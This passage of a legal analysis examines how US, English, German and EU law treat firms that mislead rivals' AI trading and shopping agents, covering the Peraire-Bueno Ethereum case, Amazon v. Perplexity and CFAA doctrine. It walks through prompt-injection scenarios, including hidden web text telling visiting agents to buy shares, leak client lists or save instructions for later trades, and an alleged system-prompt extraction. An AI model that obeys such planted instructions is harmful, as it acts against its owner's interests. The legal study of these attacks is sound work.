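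If the price doesn't move, an American case would depend on deception connected with B's trade. Some planted instructions contain an obvious falsehood. The most effective ones in Wang and Saxena's tests claimed authority over the agent, which a rival doesn't have. A bare instruction to buy contains no false statement, so a prosecutor would have to argue that hiding it from human readers and passing it off as B's own instruction was deceptive.

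Manipulation law applies only when a market price or a trade is involved. If the hidden text instead makes B's agent reveal a client list or delete a file, B needs a different claim, most likely for computer misuse.

### False feeds and the law on false news

A false report about a listed company is the clearest case, but the rules differ on who can be liable. Section 9(a)(4) of the Exchange Act applies only to someone who is buying or selling the security, or offering to, and who makes a false statement to induce a trade. The person must have known the statement was false or had reasonable grounds to believe it was. Rule 10b-5 also covers people who don't trade, but it requires intent. If A spreads a lie only to damage B and never trades the shares, Rule 10b-5 is the better basis for a case.

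Rule 180.1 prohibits false, misleading or inaccurate reports about market conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price. This prohibition applies only if the person responsible knows that the report is false or recklessly disregards that possibility. The rule exempts honest mistakes in information sent to price-reporting services.

European law is stricter on careless falsehoods. Under Article 12, A can be liable for repeating a rumour it ought to have known was false, even if it never trades. The 2013 hoax about explosions at the White House would probably count as manipulation whether or not the hackers made money from it.

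Even a sincere opinion can break the European rules. If A bets against a share, criticises it in the media and profits from the fall, Article 12 treats this as manipulation unless A properly disclosed its position to the public when it voiced the criticism. The criticism need not contain anything false, and B's agent may read it as ordinary news.

### Bait orders

A firm that places a bait order on an American futures exchange, intending to cancel it, violates the ban on spoofing. That ban doesn't cover shares, so a prosecutor would have to use the general securities rules against the same tactic in the stock market. In Europe, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers both markets.

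The legal status of real bait orders is much less certain. In the earlier example, A bought five single shares to raise B's quotes and then sold B 1,000 shares at the higher price. Section 9(a)(2) closely fits this conduct because A made a series of real trades that raised the price, and did so to induce B to buy. On these facts, an American prosecutor might win a case like the one the Norwegian prosecutor lost.

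In a futures market, A would have a better defence. The spoofing ban would not apply, because A cancelled nothing. Against a charge under Rule 180.1, A could cite Radley and argue that nobody was deceived, because A was willing to complete every trade. The prosecutor could reply that the five purchases gave a false impression of demand. The result would depend on how far the court accepted that purpose alone can make a real trade manipulative.

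### Price lures

American securities rules don't cover a price lure for ordinary goods, because those goods are not securities. The Market Abuse Regulation doesn't help B either, because it covers only financial instruments and closely related markets.

Rule 180.1 comes closer because it covers sales of any commodity in interstate commerce. Oil industry groups complained during the drafting that this could include almost every commercial transaction. The CFTC called the concern misplaced because the rule still requires fraud or manipulation. It said it expected to apply the rule to transactions related to futures or swaps markets or to commodity prices, or to conduct that could affect those markets.

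The price that firm A posts to lure firm B's software is also a genuine offer. A's hope that the software will copy the price doesn't make the offer false, and the CFTC says Rule 180.1 creates no general duty to disclose such plans.

The position changes if A lies about the price of a product such as fuel or grain. If A reports sales at invented prices to a service whose figures other traders use to value futures, A has made a false market report of the kind Rule 180.1 prohibits. In Europe, knowingly supplying false figures for a financial benchmark is also manipulation under Article 12.

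## Fraud, and whether a machine can be deceived

Fraud law can apply when Firm A misleads Firm B's agent without moving a market price, but it generally requires a false statement. In November 2026 a federal judge in New York acquitted two brothers who had taken about $25 million from other traders' bots, because prosecutors had not proved that the brothers made a false statement that mattered.

### What wire fraud requires

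The main federal offence is wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property through false statements or promises. In Neder v. United States (1999), the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material, meaning it could influence the recipient's decision. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the victim relied on it or lost money, because the statute punishes the scheme itself.

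Suppose A publishes an invented report that a mining company has lost its licence. B's agent sells 10,000 of the company's shares at $4.80, A buys them, and the price soon returns to $5.00. A has gained $2,000 through a false statement that could clearly influence the sale. But nobody at B read the report, so A might argue that the report deceived no one.

American courts have usually treated deceiving software as deceiving the people who depend on it. In 2021 a Brooklyn jury convicted Aleksandr Zhukov of wire fraud for running servers that imitated people viewing online advertisements. Software handled the sale of each view, but advertisers paid for an audience that did not exist. In Michael Coscia's spoofing case, the appeals court upheld his commodities fraud conviction even though his orders had tricked algorithms. On this view, B's agent only carries out B's decision to trade on certain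 information, so lying to the agent counts as lying to B.

Materiality can be easier to prove when software made the decision. B may be able to replay its agent's inputs with and without the false report, as Wang and Saxena did in their tests, which is impossible with a human trader.

### A trap for sandwich bots

In United States v. Peraire-Bueno, the victims' bots made sandwich trades on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum transactions usually wait in a public queue before the network carries them out. A sandwich bot scans this queue for a large purchase, buys the same token just before it, and sells just after it at the higher price the purchase caused.

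Many tokens trade through a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 100,000 tokens, and somebody posts an order to spend $10,000 on tokens. Without interference, the order would buy 9,091 tokens. If a bot spends $10,000 first, it gets the 9,091 tokens and the other buyer gets only 7,576. The bot then sells its tokens back for $11,803, a profit of $1,803 before fees.

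The bot can lose money if it buys and the expected purchase doesn't follow, so bot owners send a bundle that fixes the order of the trades. The brothers' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024) describes the bundle's route. A builder combines bundles into a block, which is a batch of transactions, and passes it through a relay to a validator. Validators each deposit 32 ether (Ethereum's currency), and the network selects one at random to propose the next block. A validator that breaks the protocol can lose part of its deposit.

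A validator that saw the trades early could rearrange them for its own benefit, so the relay hides the block's contents until the validator has signed the header, a short summary of the block. The German news site BTC-Echo describes this signature as a binding commitment to publish the block unchanged, but its legal meaning later became a central dispute.

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno ran their own validators. In April 2023 they posted eight lure transactions, timed for one validator's turn to propose a block, and several bots prepared to sandwich them. The Ultrasound relay offered the validator a block that contained the bots' trades. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), the validator signed the header with two important fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay did not check those fields and revealed the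 block's contents.

The Ethereum network rejected the block, which left the brothers free to submit another in the same turn. In it, they kept the bots' purchases and replaced their own lure purchases with large sales of tokens they already held.

In the example, the bot would spend $10,000 on 9,091 tokens as before. The brothers would then sell, say, 100,000 tokens to the pool for $57,619, which is $7,619 more than they would have received without the bot's purchase. The bot could then sell its tokens for only $2,381, so it would lose the same $7,619.

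The real bots lost about $25 million in 12 seconds. The brothers' validator paid a penalty of one ether, worth $1,800 at the time, according to Protos' *$25 million Ethereum MEV exploit puts ‘Code Is Law’ on trial*.

### The hung jury

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. Protos also lists a charge of conspiracy to receive stolen property.

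The brothers asked Judge Jessica Clarke to dismiss the case. They argued that they had made no false statement that could have altered the bots' pre-programmed trades, and that the bots' own trades had caused the losses. They also argued that they had no fair warning that such a tactic was criminal, citing a 2021 report of a trader who had made $250,000 by trapping similar bots. The case went to trial anyway in October 2025.

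Prosecutors mainly argued that the brothers had posed as an honest validator. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* reports the defence's reply that a validator is only code, and that code cannot pose as anything. Prosecutors also pointed to the zeros in the header and described the lures as a bait and switch. The defence compared the brothers' tactic to stealing a base in baseball, a bold move that the rules allow.

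Other evidence suggested that the brothers expected trouble. They had set up two companies in advance, and prosecutors alleged that they moved the profits through several digital wallets and searched online for how to "wash crypto". This may help to prove intent, but it can't make up for the lack of a false statement.

The jurors could not agree after three days of deliberation, and Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025. IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial* reports that several jurors had lost sleep and half had broken down in tears. One later told prosecutors that the jury had struggled to find the right legal standard.

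Prosecutors wanted a second trial in 2026. The defence asked Clarke for a judgment of acquittal, which a judge can grant if the evidence is too weak to support a conviction. She granted it on 16 November 2026.

### Why Judge Clarke acquitted the brothers

Clarke accepted that the brothers had hidden their plans and might have undermined the purpose of the relay software, but she found no material misrepresentation in any step of the scheme.

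The brothers promised nothing by posting the lures, because posting a transaction in a public queue doesn't tell anyone that it will appear in a particular bundle or block. Clarke remarked that no trader who posts a transaction would agree to a sandwich attack. The lures were also real transactions, and Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026) notes that the network carried them out less than a minute later. This part of the ruling is convincing, because the bots' owners had inferred what would happen next without any assurance from the brothers.

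The zeros were not material, because the relay never checked the two fields and they did not affect its behaviour. This follows from the definition of materiality, but it awkwardly means that the less a program checks, the fewer false entries can be material. Relays have since tightened their checks.

The reasoning about the zeros also suggests that Clarke did not think it impossible to deceive software. If she had, it would not have mattered whether the relay checked the fields. She asked whether a false entry had influenced a program, much as a court would ask whether a false statement had influenced a person.

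The signature did influence the relay, which revealed the block only after receiving one. If signing meant "I will publish this block", the brothers' signature was a false promise, because they planned to publish a different block. But Clarke found that prosecutors had not proved that signing meant this. It could also have been a commitment to propose the block or pay a penalty, which the brothers' validator did pay.

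This is the most debatable step in her argument. A penalty of $1,800 offers little protection for trades worth millions, and hiding a block until the validator signs makes most sense if users treat the signature as a promise. Clarke answered that users' expectations of a system don't amount to a promise by its other users.

Prosecutors replied more broadly that anyone who acts as a validator implicitly agrees to behave like a legitimate one, according to the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group that supported the defence. They compared this with spoofing, where an order implies a willingness to trade although the trader never says so.

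Clarke rejected the comparison because spoofers trade on regulated markets whose rules prohibit the practice. Ethereum was a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", and the evidence at trial described how its software worked, not rules that the brothers had to follow. She concluded that they might have frustrated the "spirit" of the relay system's design, but that this was not fraud.

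The DeFi Education Fund also objected, on constitutional grounds, that people must be able to know in advance what is criminal. If prosecutors can infer rules of conduct from what other users expected, a software developer can only guess what the rules are. The objection is strong against the honest-validator theory but weaker where someone tells an ordinary lie. The group itself accepts that selling oceanfront property in Arizona is fraud whether the buyer pays through a bank or in ether.

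### Whether prosecutors can appeal

Prosecutors almost certainly cannot appeal the brothers' acquittal. In United States v. Martin Linen Supply Co. (1977), a jury had also failed to agree, and the trial judge then acquitted the defendants. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the constitutional ban on trying someone twice for the same offence prevented an appeal, because a government victory would have led to another trial or further fact-finding.

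The acquittal is therefore very likely final, but it is a trial judge's decision and doesn't bind other judges. Clarke also ruled only on the crimes prosecutors had charged and left open whether the brothers had committed others. The DeFi Education Fund itself argued that computer misuse law was more suitable, though its requirements are hard to meet.

### The Eisenberg case

Clarke relied on a May 2025 ruling about Avraham Eisenberg, who had obtained over $100 million from the cryptocurrency platform Mango Markets. Eisenberg drove up the price of the platform's token, MNGO, and borrowed against a position that had gained value as a result. For example, if a position rises with the price of 100 million tokens, raising that price from 4 cents to 44 cents adds $40 million to the position. A program that lends against current prices will count the full gain as collateral.

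A jury convicted Eisenberg of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation, but Judge Arun Subramanian then acquitted him of wire fraud. The judge found that the evidence did not support the jury's conclusion that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango Markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The platform ran on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions automatically.

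The judge vacated the two commodities convictions on the separate ground that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. They had to show that an essential part of those offences happened in the Southern District of New York. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that prosecutors relied on two connections to the district. A vendor to one of the exchanges Eisenberg had used had staff in Manhattan who helped to identify the manipulation, and an investor in Poughkeepsie had tried to withdraw MNGO. The judge found neither connection sufficient.

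The ruling therefore didn't clear the trading that raised the price, and it left prosecutors to decide whether to bring the commodities charges again. They could also appeal the wire fraud acquittal, because Eisenberg's jury had returned a guilty verdict that a higher court could restore without a new trial. Prosecutors lack that route in the Peraire-Bueno case. In November 2026 Clarke relied on the acquittal, which suggests that no higher court had reversed it by then.

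### Lying to a computer or exploiting its code

In an earlier American case, the court distinguished lying to a computer from exploiting a flaw in it. In October 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko, a Ukrainian trader, allegedly hacked a server to read the poor results of IMS Health, an American company, before their release. He bet against its shares and made about $286,000. The SEC sued him under section 10(b), which requires a deceptive or manipulative device.

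The Second Circuit held in SEC v. Dorozhko (2009) that pretending to be someone else to gain access to information is plainly deceptive. It was not sure that exploiting a weakness in a program's code is deceptive rather than mere theft, so it sent the case back to the trial court to determine how the hacker got in. The court evidently thought that a person could deceive a computer. The decision interprets securities law, but the distinction is useful for wire fraud too. The brothers' use of zeros in the header looks more like exploiting a weakness than giving a false name.

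In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, a false representation made to a machine can be fraud. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss, whether or not any person or machine believes it. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention".

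German law avoids the question of whether a machine can be deceived by making computer fraud a separate offence. Ordinary fraud requires a human being to make a mistake, so legislators added section 263a to the Criminal Code in 1986. It covers anyone who, intending to gain unlawfully, damages another's property by influencing the result of a data-processing operation. The person may do this through an incorrectly designed program, incorrect or incomplete data, unauthorised use of data, or another unauthorised influence on the process. Section 371 of Norway's Penal Code is similar.

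| Law | What A must do | Whether software can be the recipient | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud | Use a material misrepresentation in a scheme | Not stated; courts usually look to the owner | A must aim to obtain money or property |
| Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | Dishonestly make a representation that A knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading | Yes | A must intend a gain or a loss |
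| German section 263a | Use incorrect or incomplete data, or influence the process without authority in another way | Yes | B must suffer a loss, and A must intend an unlawful gain |

The Fraud Act has no separate materiality requirement, so an English prosecutor in the Peraire-Bueno case would not have needed to show that the relay checked the zeros. The prosecutor would still have had to explain what the header represented and why it was untrue.

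### A false feed

The Ethereum ruling would not help A much if A planted a false report. The terms of use mattered in that case because prosecutors had to find an implied promise, whereas a report that invents a licence withdrawal is itself a false statement.

American prosecutors still have to show that A was trying to obtain money or property. They can show this if A buys B's shares cheaply, as in the mining example. If A only wants B's agent to lose money to strangers, wire fraud is a poor fit, but the English offence applies because an intention to cause loss is enough.

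A false report that changes an agent's trades may support a wire fraud charge even if the agent's owner loses no money. In Kousisis v. United States (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who uses a material lie to bring about a transaction can be guilty without intending to cause the victim an economic loss.

Vague claims are harder to prosecute. Vague statements about market mood often swayed Wang and Saxena's small agent, so they may well be material to such an agent. But a prosecutor would have trouble proving that "investors seem nervous" is false, unless there is evidence that A didn't believe it.

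### Whether a hidden instruction is a statement

An instruction is neither true nor false, so a prosecutor who wants to call it a misrepresentation has to find a claim that comes with it.

Sometimes A's hidden text contains an explicit false statement of fact, such as that B's compliance department has approved the purchase. Text that imitates a message from B, the agent's owner, falsely implies that B wrote it. Both resemble the false identity in Dorozhko, and both could be material, since the agent may follow the instruction only because it appears to come from B.

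A bare instruction on A's own web page is closer to exploiting a weakness in code. If the prosecutor argued that A had passed the instruction off as B's, A could answer that it never said who the instruction came from, and that B chose to send an agent to the page. If other judges follow Clarke's reasoning, B's expectation that web pages contain only information would not count as a promise by A.

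Section 2(5) of the Fraud Act allows a machine to receive a representation, but there must still be one, so the subsection doesn't solve this problem. A representation can concern a person's state of mind, so a prosecutor might argue that the text falsely implied that B wanted the purchase.

German law fits better because its last category requires no statement. A hidden instruction that makes B's agent buy A's shares at an inflated price influences a data-processing operation, and B plainly has not authorised A to instruct the agent. The remaining question would be whether publishing text on one's own website counts as unauthorised influence when B's agent fetches it.

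### True data that misleads

Suppose A owns a data service that B's pricing agent uses. Ten rivals sell a product that used to cost $100. Three have cut their price to $90 and seven have raised it to $110, so the average is $104. A's service lists only the three $90 prices, which are correct, under the heading "market prices", and B's agent charges $89.

American law can treat this as a half-truth, a true statement that misleads because it omits something important. The heading wrongly implies that the list represents the market. The English and German definitions also fit this example well, because the English one expressly covers misleading representations and the German one covers incomplete data.

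Changing only the format, as Lee and Park did when they wrote prices in cents, keeps the information true and complete, even if a language model may respond to it differently.

A's knowledge of this quirk might make the format material. In Neder, the Supreme Court quoted a tort rule that a matter can be material if the speaker knows the recipient treats it as important, even though a reasonable person would not. But materiality is separate from falsity, and a true statement doesn't become false because its author knows how a machine will react to it. German prosecutors might still use the category of unauthorised influence if A edited B's prompt without permission.

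A selfish motive doesn't make a true figure false. In United States v. Connolly (2022), the Second Circuit reversed the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders who had asked colleagues to submit interest rates that would benefit their trades. The rates were used to calculate LIBOR, a benchmark based on what banks said they would pay to borrow. The court reversed because prosecutors had failed to prove that the bank could not have borrowed at the rates it submitted.

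### Bait orders, price lures and markets with rules

Rulings about Ethereum and Mango Markets are poor guides to spoofing on a regulated exchange. The DeFi Education Fund cites United States v. Bases (2022), in which the exchange's rules required every order to represent a genuine intention to trade at the stated quantity and price. A trader who accepts such a rule and then places an order he intends to cancel makes a false statement about his intentions. B's software treats the order as a sign of demand, so the statement is also material.

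Even under that rule, a bait order that A will honour is a true representation, unless a court accepts that it also implies something about why A wants the shares. The same dispute over motive arises in manipulation law.

Under German law, it might matter how A learned about B's software. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a player committed computer fraud by using illegally obtained knowledge of a gaming machine's program to empty the machine. The decision would be a weak precedent against someone like the two Norwegian day traders, who worked out Timber Hill's rule by watching ordinary trading.

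Many markets, such as online marketplaces and retail brokers, fall between Ethereum and a futures exchange. They are private businesses whose terms of use may prohibit fake listings or manipulative orders. Steptoe suggests that binding terms might have brought the brothers' conduct closer to spoofing. But the terms are usually a contract between A and the platform, so B would have to show that by accepting them, A also told other users something. Breaking a rule isn't automatically a lie, and vague terms would raise the same problem of fair warning as an unwritten code of conduct.

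A price lure contains no misrepresentation as long as A honours the price. But suppose A lists a single unit cheaply so that it can buy B's stock at a lower price, and intends from the start to cancel any order for that unit. The listing is then false in the same way as a spoofed bid, and the scheme could be wire fraud even though no person at B saw the listing.

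## Computer misuse and unauthorised access

A hidden instruction that contains no false statement is hard to prosecute as fraud. Computer misuse law seems to fit better because it depends on permission, and Firm B never gave Firm A permission to direct B's agent. But these laws mainly target people who break into computers, and A only writes the instruction on its own website, where B's agent retrieves it.

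### Two offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Two offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) might cover planted text. The access offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information. The damage offence applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorisation, even if they never access the computer. Both offences apply to practically every computer connected to the internet.

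Most cases depend on four terms:

- *Access* means entering a computer system, or a part of it such as a folder or database.
- *Authorisation* is permission to enter. The act doesn't define it, but a person exceeds authorised access by entering with permission and then obtaining or altering information that he or she is not entitled to obtain or alter.
- *Damage* is any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information.
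- *Loss* is the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, such as investigating it and restoring data. It also includes lost revenue and similar costs that result from an interruption of service.

Victims can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as well as report the offence to prosecutors. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company suing over unauthorised access must show at least $5,000 of loss within one year.

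### Van Buren v. United States

For years, American courts disagreed about whether people who had permission to use a computer exceeded their authorised access by using it for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. His password was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain records from that database.

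The Court called its test a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. A person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system, and a bad motive does not make permitted access unauthorised. The Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and workplace rules can too.

The ruling would help A if A influenced B's agent through an intermediary. Suppose A owns the service that formats market data for B's pricing agent, one way to carry out the attack that Lee and Park tested. A already has permission to edit that data, so adding a misleading remark would misuse its access without exceeding it. If A instead stole a password to make the same edit, its access would be unauthorised.

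### Who accesses what when A plants text

Suppose A owns shares in a small company that trade at $3.00. A hides an instruction on its website for visiting AI agents to buy 20,000 of the shares at up to $3.10. B's agent fetches the page while researching the company, follows the instruction, and buys A's shares at $3.10, overpaying by $2,000.

The attacker, A, accesses only its own server when it writes the text. The victim, B, then accesses that server when its agent fetches the page, but B does nothing wrong by this. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorisation.

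A might still have a contract claim against B if the terms of A's website ban automated visitors. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

B's agent then logs in to B's brokerage account with B's credentials and places the order. It has permission for every step. The access offence could apply only if a court treated A as having entered the account through B's agent.

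A must also have obtained information. A makes money from the trade but learns little beyond the fact that its shares have sold. Other instructions would produce different results.

| What the hidden text makes B's agent do | Information A obtains | Damage to B's system |
|---|---|---|
| Buy A's shares at a high price | Almost none | Doubtful |
| Send A a list of B's clients | The list | Doubtful |
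| Overwrite B's saved trading strategy | None | Clear |
| Save the instruction and follow it in later trades | None | Probable |

A third CFAA offence is obtaining anything of value by accessing a computer with intent to defraud, which would include A's $2,000. It also requires the access to be unauthorised or to exceed authorisation, so A would have the same defence.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The closest appeals court ruling concerns an AI shopping assistant. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that carries out tasks for the user. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers.

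Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the Comet assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, and in March 2026 a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026 because Amazon was unlikely to win. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that the court used Van Buren's definition of access as entering a system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court took this to mean a person. McCarthy (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on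 Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. On this reading, the user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help.

The court distinguished Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), in which a company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. It also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Amazon were right, people might commit a crime simply by using an AI browser.

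The court limited its decision to the two computer misuse statutes and the facts before it, and left contract and tort claims open. Cooley notes that the result might differ if an AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly.

On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger panel to rehear the case, according to Yona, a writer for the legal site FindLaw. Amazon argued that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents entering secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court denied the request on 10 September and left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

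Amazon then amended its complaint, relying more on contract law and accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that the district judge had trimmed the new complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. If the assistant contacts Amazon differently on those devices, the main reason for the August ruling may not apply to them.

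### What the ruling means for someone who plants text

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning gives A a strong argument. Perplexity's servers sent the assistant instructions for navigating a customer's Amazon account, and the court still held that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief on Perplexity's side, notes that the court did not consider these instructions enough control to count as access. A's hidden text is also an instruction to somebody else's tool, and A's server is even less involved with B's account, since it only sends a page when B's agent requests one.

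B can reply that the assistant was doing what its user wanted, whereas B's agent is doing what A wants when it buys the overpriced shares. If whoever directs a tool is the one who accesses a computer with it, A has used B's agent to access B's account. Holding A responsible would also pose no danger to ordinary users of AI browsers, whom the court was trying to protect.

A literal reading of the ruling could leave nobody responsible. Suppose the hidden text tells B's agent to log in to a supplier's system and copy its confidential prices. If access through an agent counts only as the user's access, B has accessed the supplier's system, but not intentionally, and so has committed no offence. A intended the access but, on this reading, did not access the system.

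A court would probably try to avoid that outcome. The ruling doesn't prevent that, because it concerned an agent following its user's wishes, and it binds only federal courts in the western states. In comments on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman notes that a software provider could still become the legally relevant actor if it did enough to help its users, though nobody knows how much would be enough.

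### Whether a bad trade is damage

B can avoid the dispute over access by relying on the damage offence. A puts the text on its page so that B's agent will fetch it, and A's server transmits the page. In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, a student article in the *Cornell Policy Review*, Khanna doubts that this is enough, because ordinary language may not be a "program, information, code, or command", and A may not cause the transmission if the agent makes its own decisions along the way.

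His doubt about language seems weak, since any text is information and a hidden instruction is also a command in the everyday sense. The Ninth Circuit's view of an agent as a tool helps B on causation. A tool's response to text is part of how it works, so it is hard to treat that response as an independent choice that relieves A of responsibility.

Proving damage is harder. In Van Buren, the Supreme Court described damage and loss under the CFAA as technological harms, such as the corruption of files. After the trade, B's system still works, its code and model weights are unchanged, and the brokerage account correctly shows 20,000 shares bought at $3.10.

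B would have to argue that the agent's integrity was impaired when it followed an outsider's instruction. United States v. Yücel (2015), a case about malware that let its users control other people's computers, gives this argument some support. A federal judge in New York accepted that a computer's integrity is impaired once it no longer responds only to its owner's commands. But that malware stayed on the victim's machine and gave lasting control, whereas a planted instruction may affect only a single trade.

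Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union (2011) also helps B a little, because it confirms that a sender can cause damage without access. A union had flooded a building company with phone calls and emails. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected the access claim because anyone may call or email a business. It let the damage claim proceed because the messages had reduced the company's ability to use its systems. B's agent, however, remained fully usable after the bad trade.

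B's case is much stronger if the planted instruction persists. Some agents save notes for later use, and if the instruction gets into those notes, it changes stored data and could affect every later trade. B would then have altered data to find and repair, as it would after an ordinary malware infection.

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) uses the CFAA to show how unclear the boundary of hacking becomes when an attacker can trick a machine without entering its computer. For example, someone can alter a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it and acts differently.

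A broad reading of "integrity" would cover far too much. If any bad decision that A induced counted as damage, publishing a false news report would be hacking whenever a program acted on it. Website owners also have good reasons to write instructions for machines. Many publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid.

A court could hold that text causes "damage" only if it replaces the owner's instructions, and not if it only informs the agent's decision. Planted text would then count as damage and the false feed would not, but some attacks would be hard to classify. For example, an analyst agent could follow Na and colleagues' directives without abandoning its task.

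A must also have intended the damage. If a court accepts that loss of control is damage, the hidden text is good evidence of intent, because A has little reason to hide an innocent notice from human readers.

### Counting B's loss

The $5,000 requirement can produce strange results. Suppose B overpaid for the shares by only $2,000. It then pays a consultant $4,000 to find out why its agent bought them, and its own staff spend 30 hours at $60 an hour checking the agent's other decisions. The response has cost $5,800, which is enough for a lawsuit.

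Suppose B loses $300,000 on the trade but finds the hidden text in an afternoon, at a cost of $500. The trading loss probably doesn't count towards the $5,000 threshold, because it was neither a cost of responding nor the result of an interruption of service. B might therefore be unable to sue under the CFAA. Prosecutors don't need to show $5,000 of loss for the basic offence, but a loss of that size can raise the maximum sentence for intentional damage from one year to ten.

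Courts can interpret response costs broadly. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the district judge counted the time Amazon's employees spent building tools to block Comet and detect later attempts. The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction because of its view of access, not the judge's treatment of costs.

### The argument that indirect injection escapes the law

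Khanna argues that the CFAA fails to cover indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes instructions on a page that the agent is allowed to read, and the agent then uses valid credentials for everything it does. Nobody bypasses an access restriction, and the agent cannot form the intent that the statute requires.

Khanna's own article contains part of a reply. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a search box or other web form, and the website's database carries it out. Anyone may use the form, so this attacker also seems to pass through an open gate. But Khanna quotes the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who considers SQL injection unauthorised and illegal because it goes against the intended function and violates norms about how people may obtain information. If Kerr is right, permission to submit text does not include permission to make the system execute it.

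The comparison is imperfect because an SQL attacker sends the command to the victim's server, while A waits for B's agent to collect it. That difference shouldn't be decisive, because a web page that installs malware on visitors' computers also does nothing until a visitor's browser requests it, and the request is no defence for the person who wrote the malware.

Federal criminal law also covers people who act through others. Under section 2(b) of Title 18, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if he performed it himself is punishable as if he had. If A would commit an offence by entering B's system and copying the client list, A may also commit one by getting B's agent to copy it. The agent's lack of intent would not matter, because A had the intent. The rule applies to prosecutions and might not help B in a lawsuit.

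These replies are persuasive when the hidden text makes the agent hand over confidential data or change stored files. They are much weaker when it only causes a single bad trade, because A obtains almost no information and B's system is unchanged afterwards. Khanna is probably right that the CFAA leaves a gap for that kind of attack, which he wants Congress to close by amending the act.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

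Companies have already accused competitors of prompt injection in court, but in these cases someone allegedly typed the instructions directly into a rival's service. OpenEvidence, an American company, runs an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 it sued Pathway Medical, a Canadian competitor, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Mullie registered using the professional number of a medical worker in Florida. He then allegedly mixed medical questions with requests for the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its language model. OpenEvidence accepts that companies test each other's products, which it compares to a soda maker tasting a rival's drink, but it likens prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe.

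Pathway gave a very different account in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It said the case concerned a single 15-minute chat in which the system kept replying that the question was outside its scope. According to Pathway, Mullie was a doctor licensed in Canada, so he had no American number to enter, and he had used his real name and email address. Pathway added that OpenEvidence's own technical lead had opened a Pathway account while falsely claiming to be a credentialed physician.

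Pathway argued that the CFAA does not apply to public websites, and that OpenEvidence had not alleged that anyone obtained information from its computers. The first argument fits the limited version that OpenEvidence offers to everyone. It fits the full version less well, because OpenEvidence reserves that version for healthcare professionals and asks for a professional number at registration. That check resembles an access restriction, although a check that accepts an invalid number is a weak barrier. The second argument is the stronger defence if the chatbot revealed nothing.

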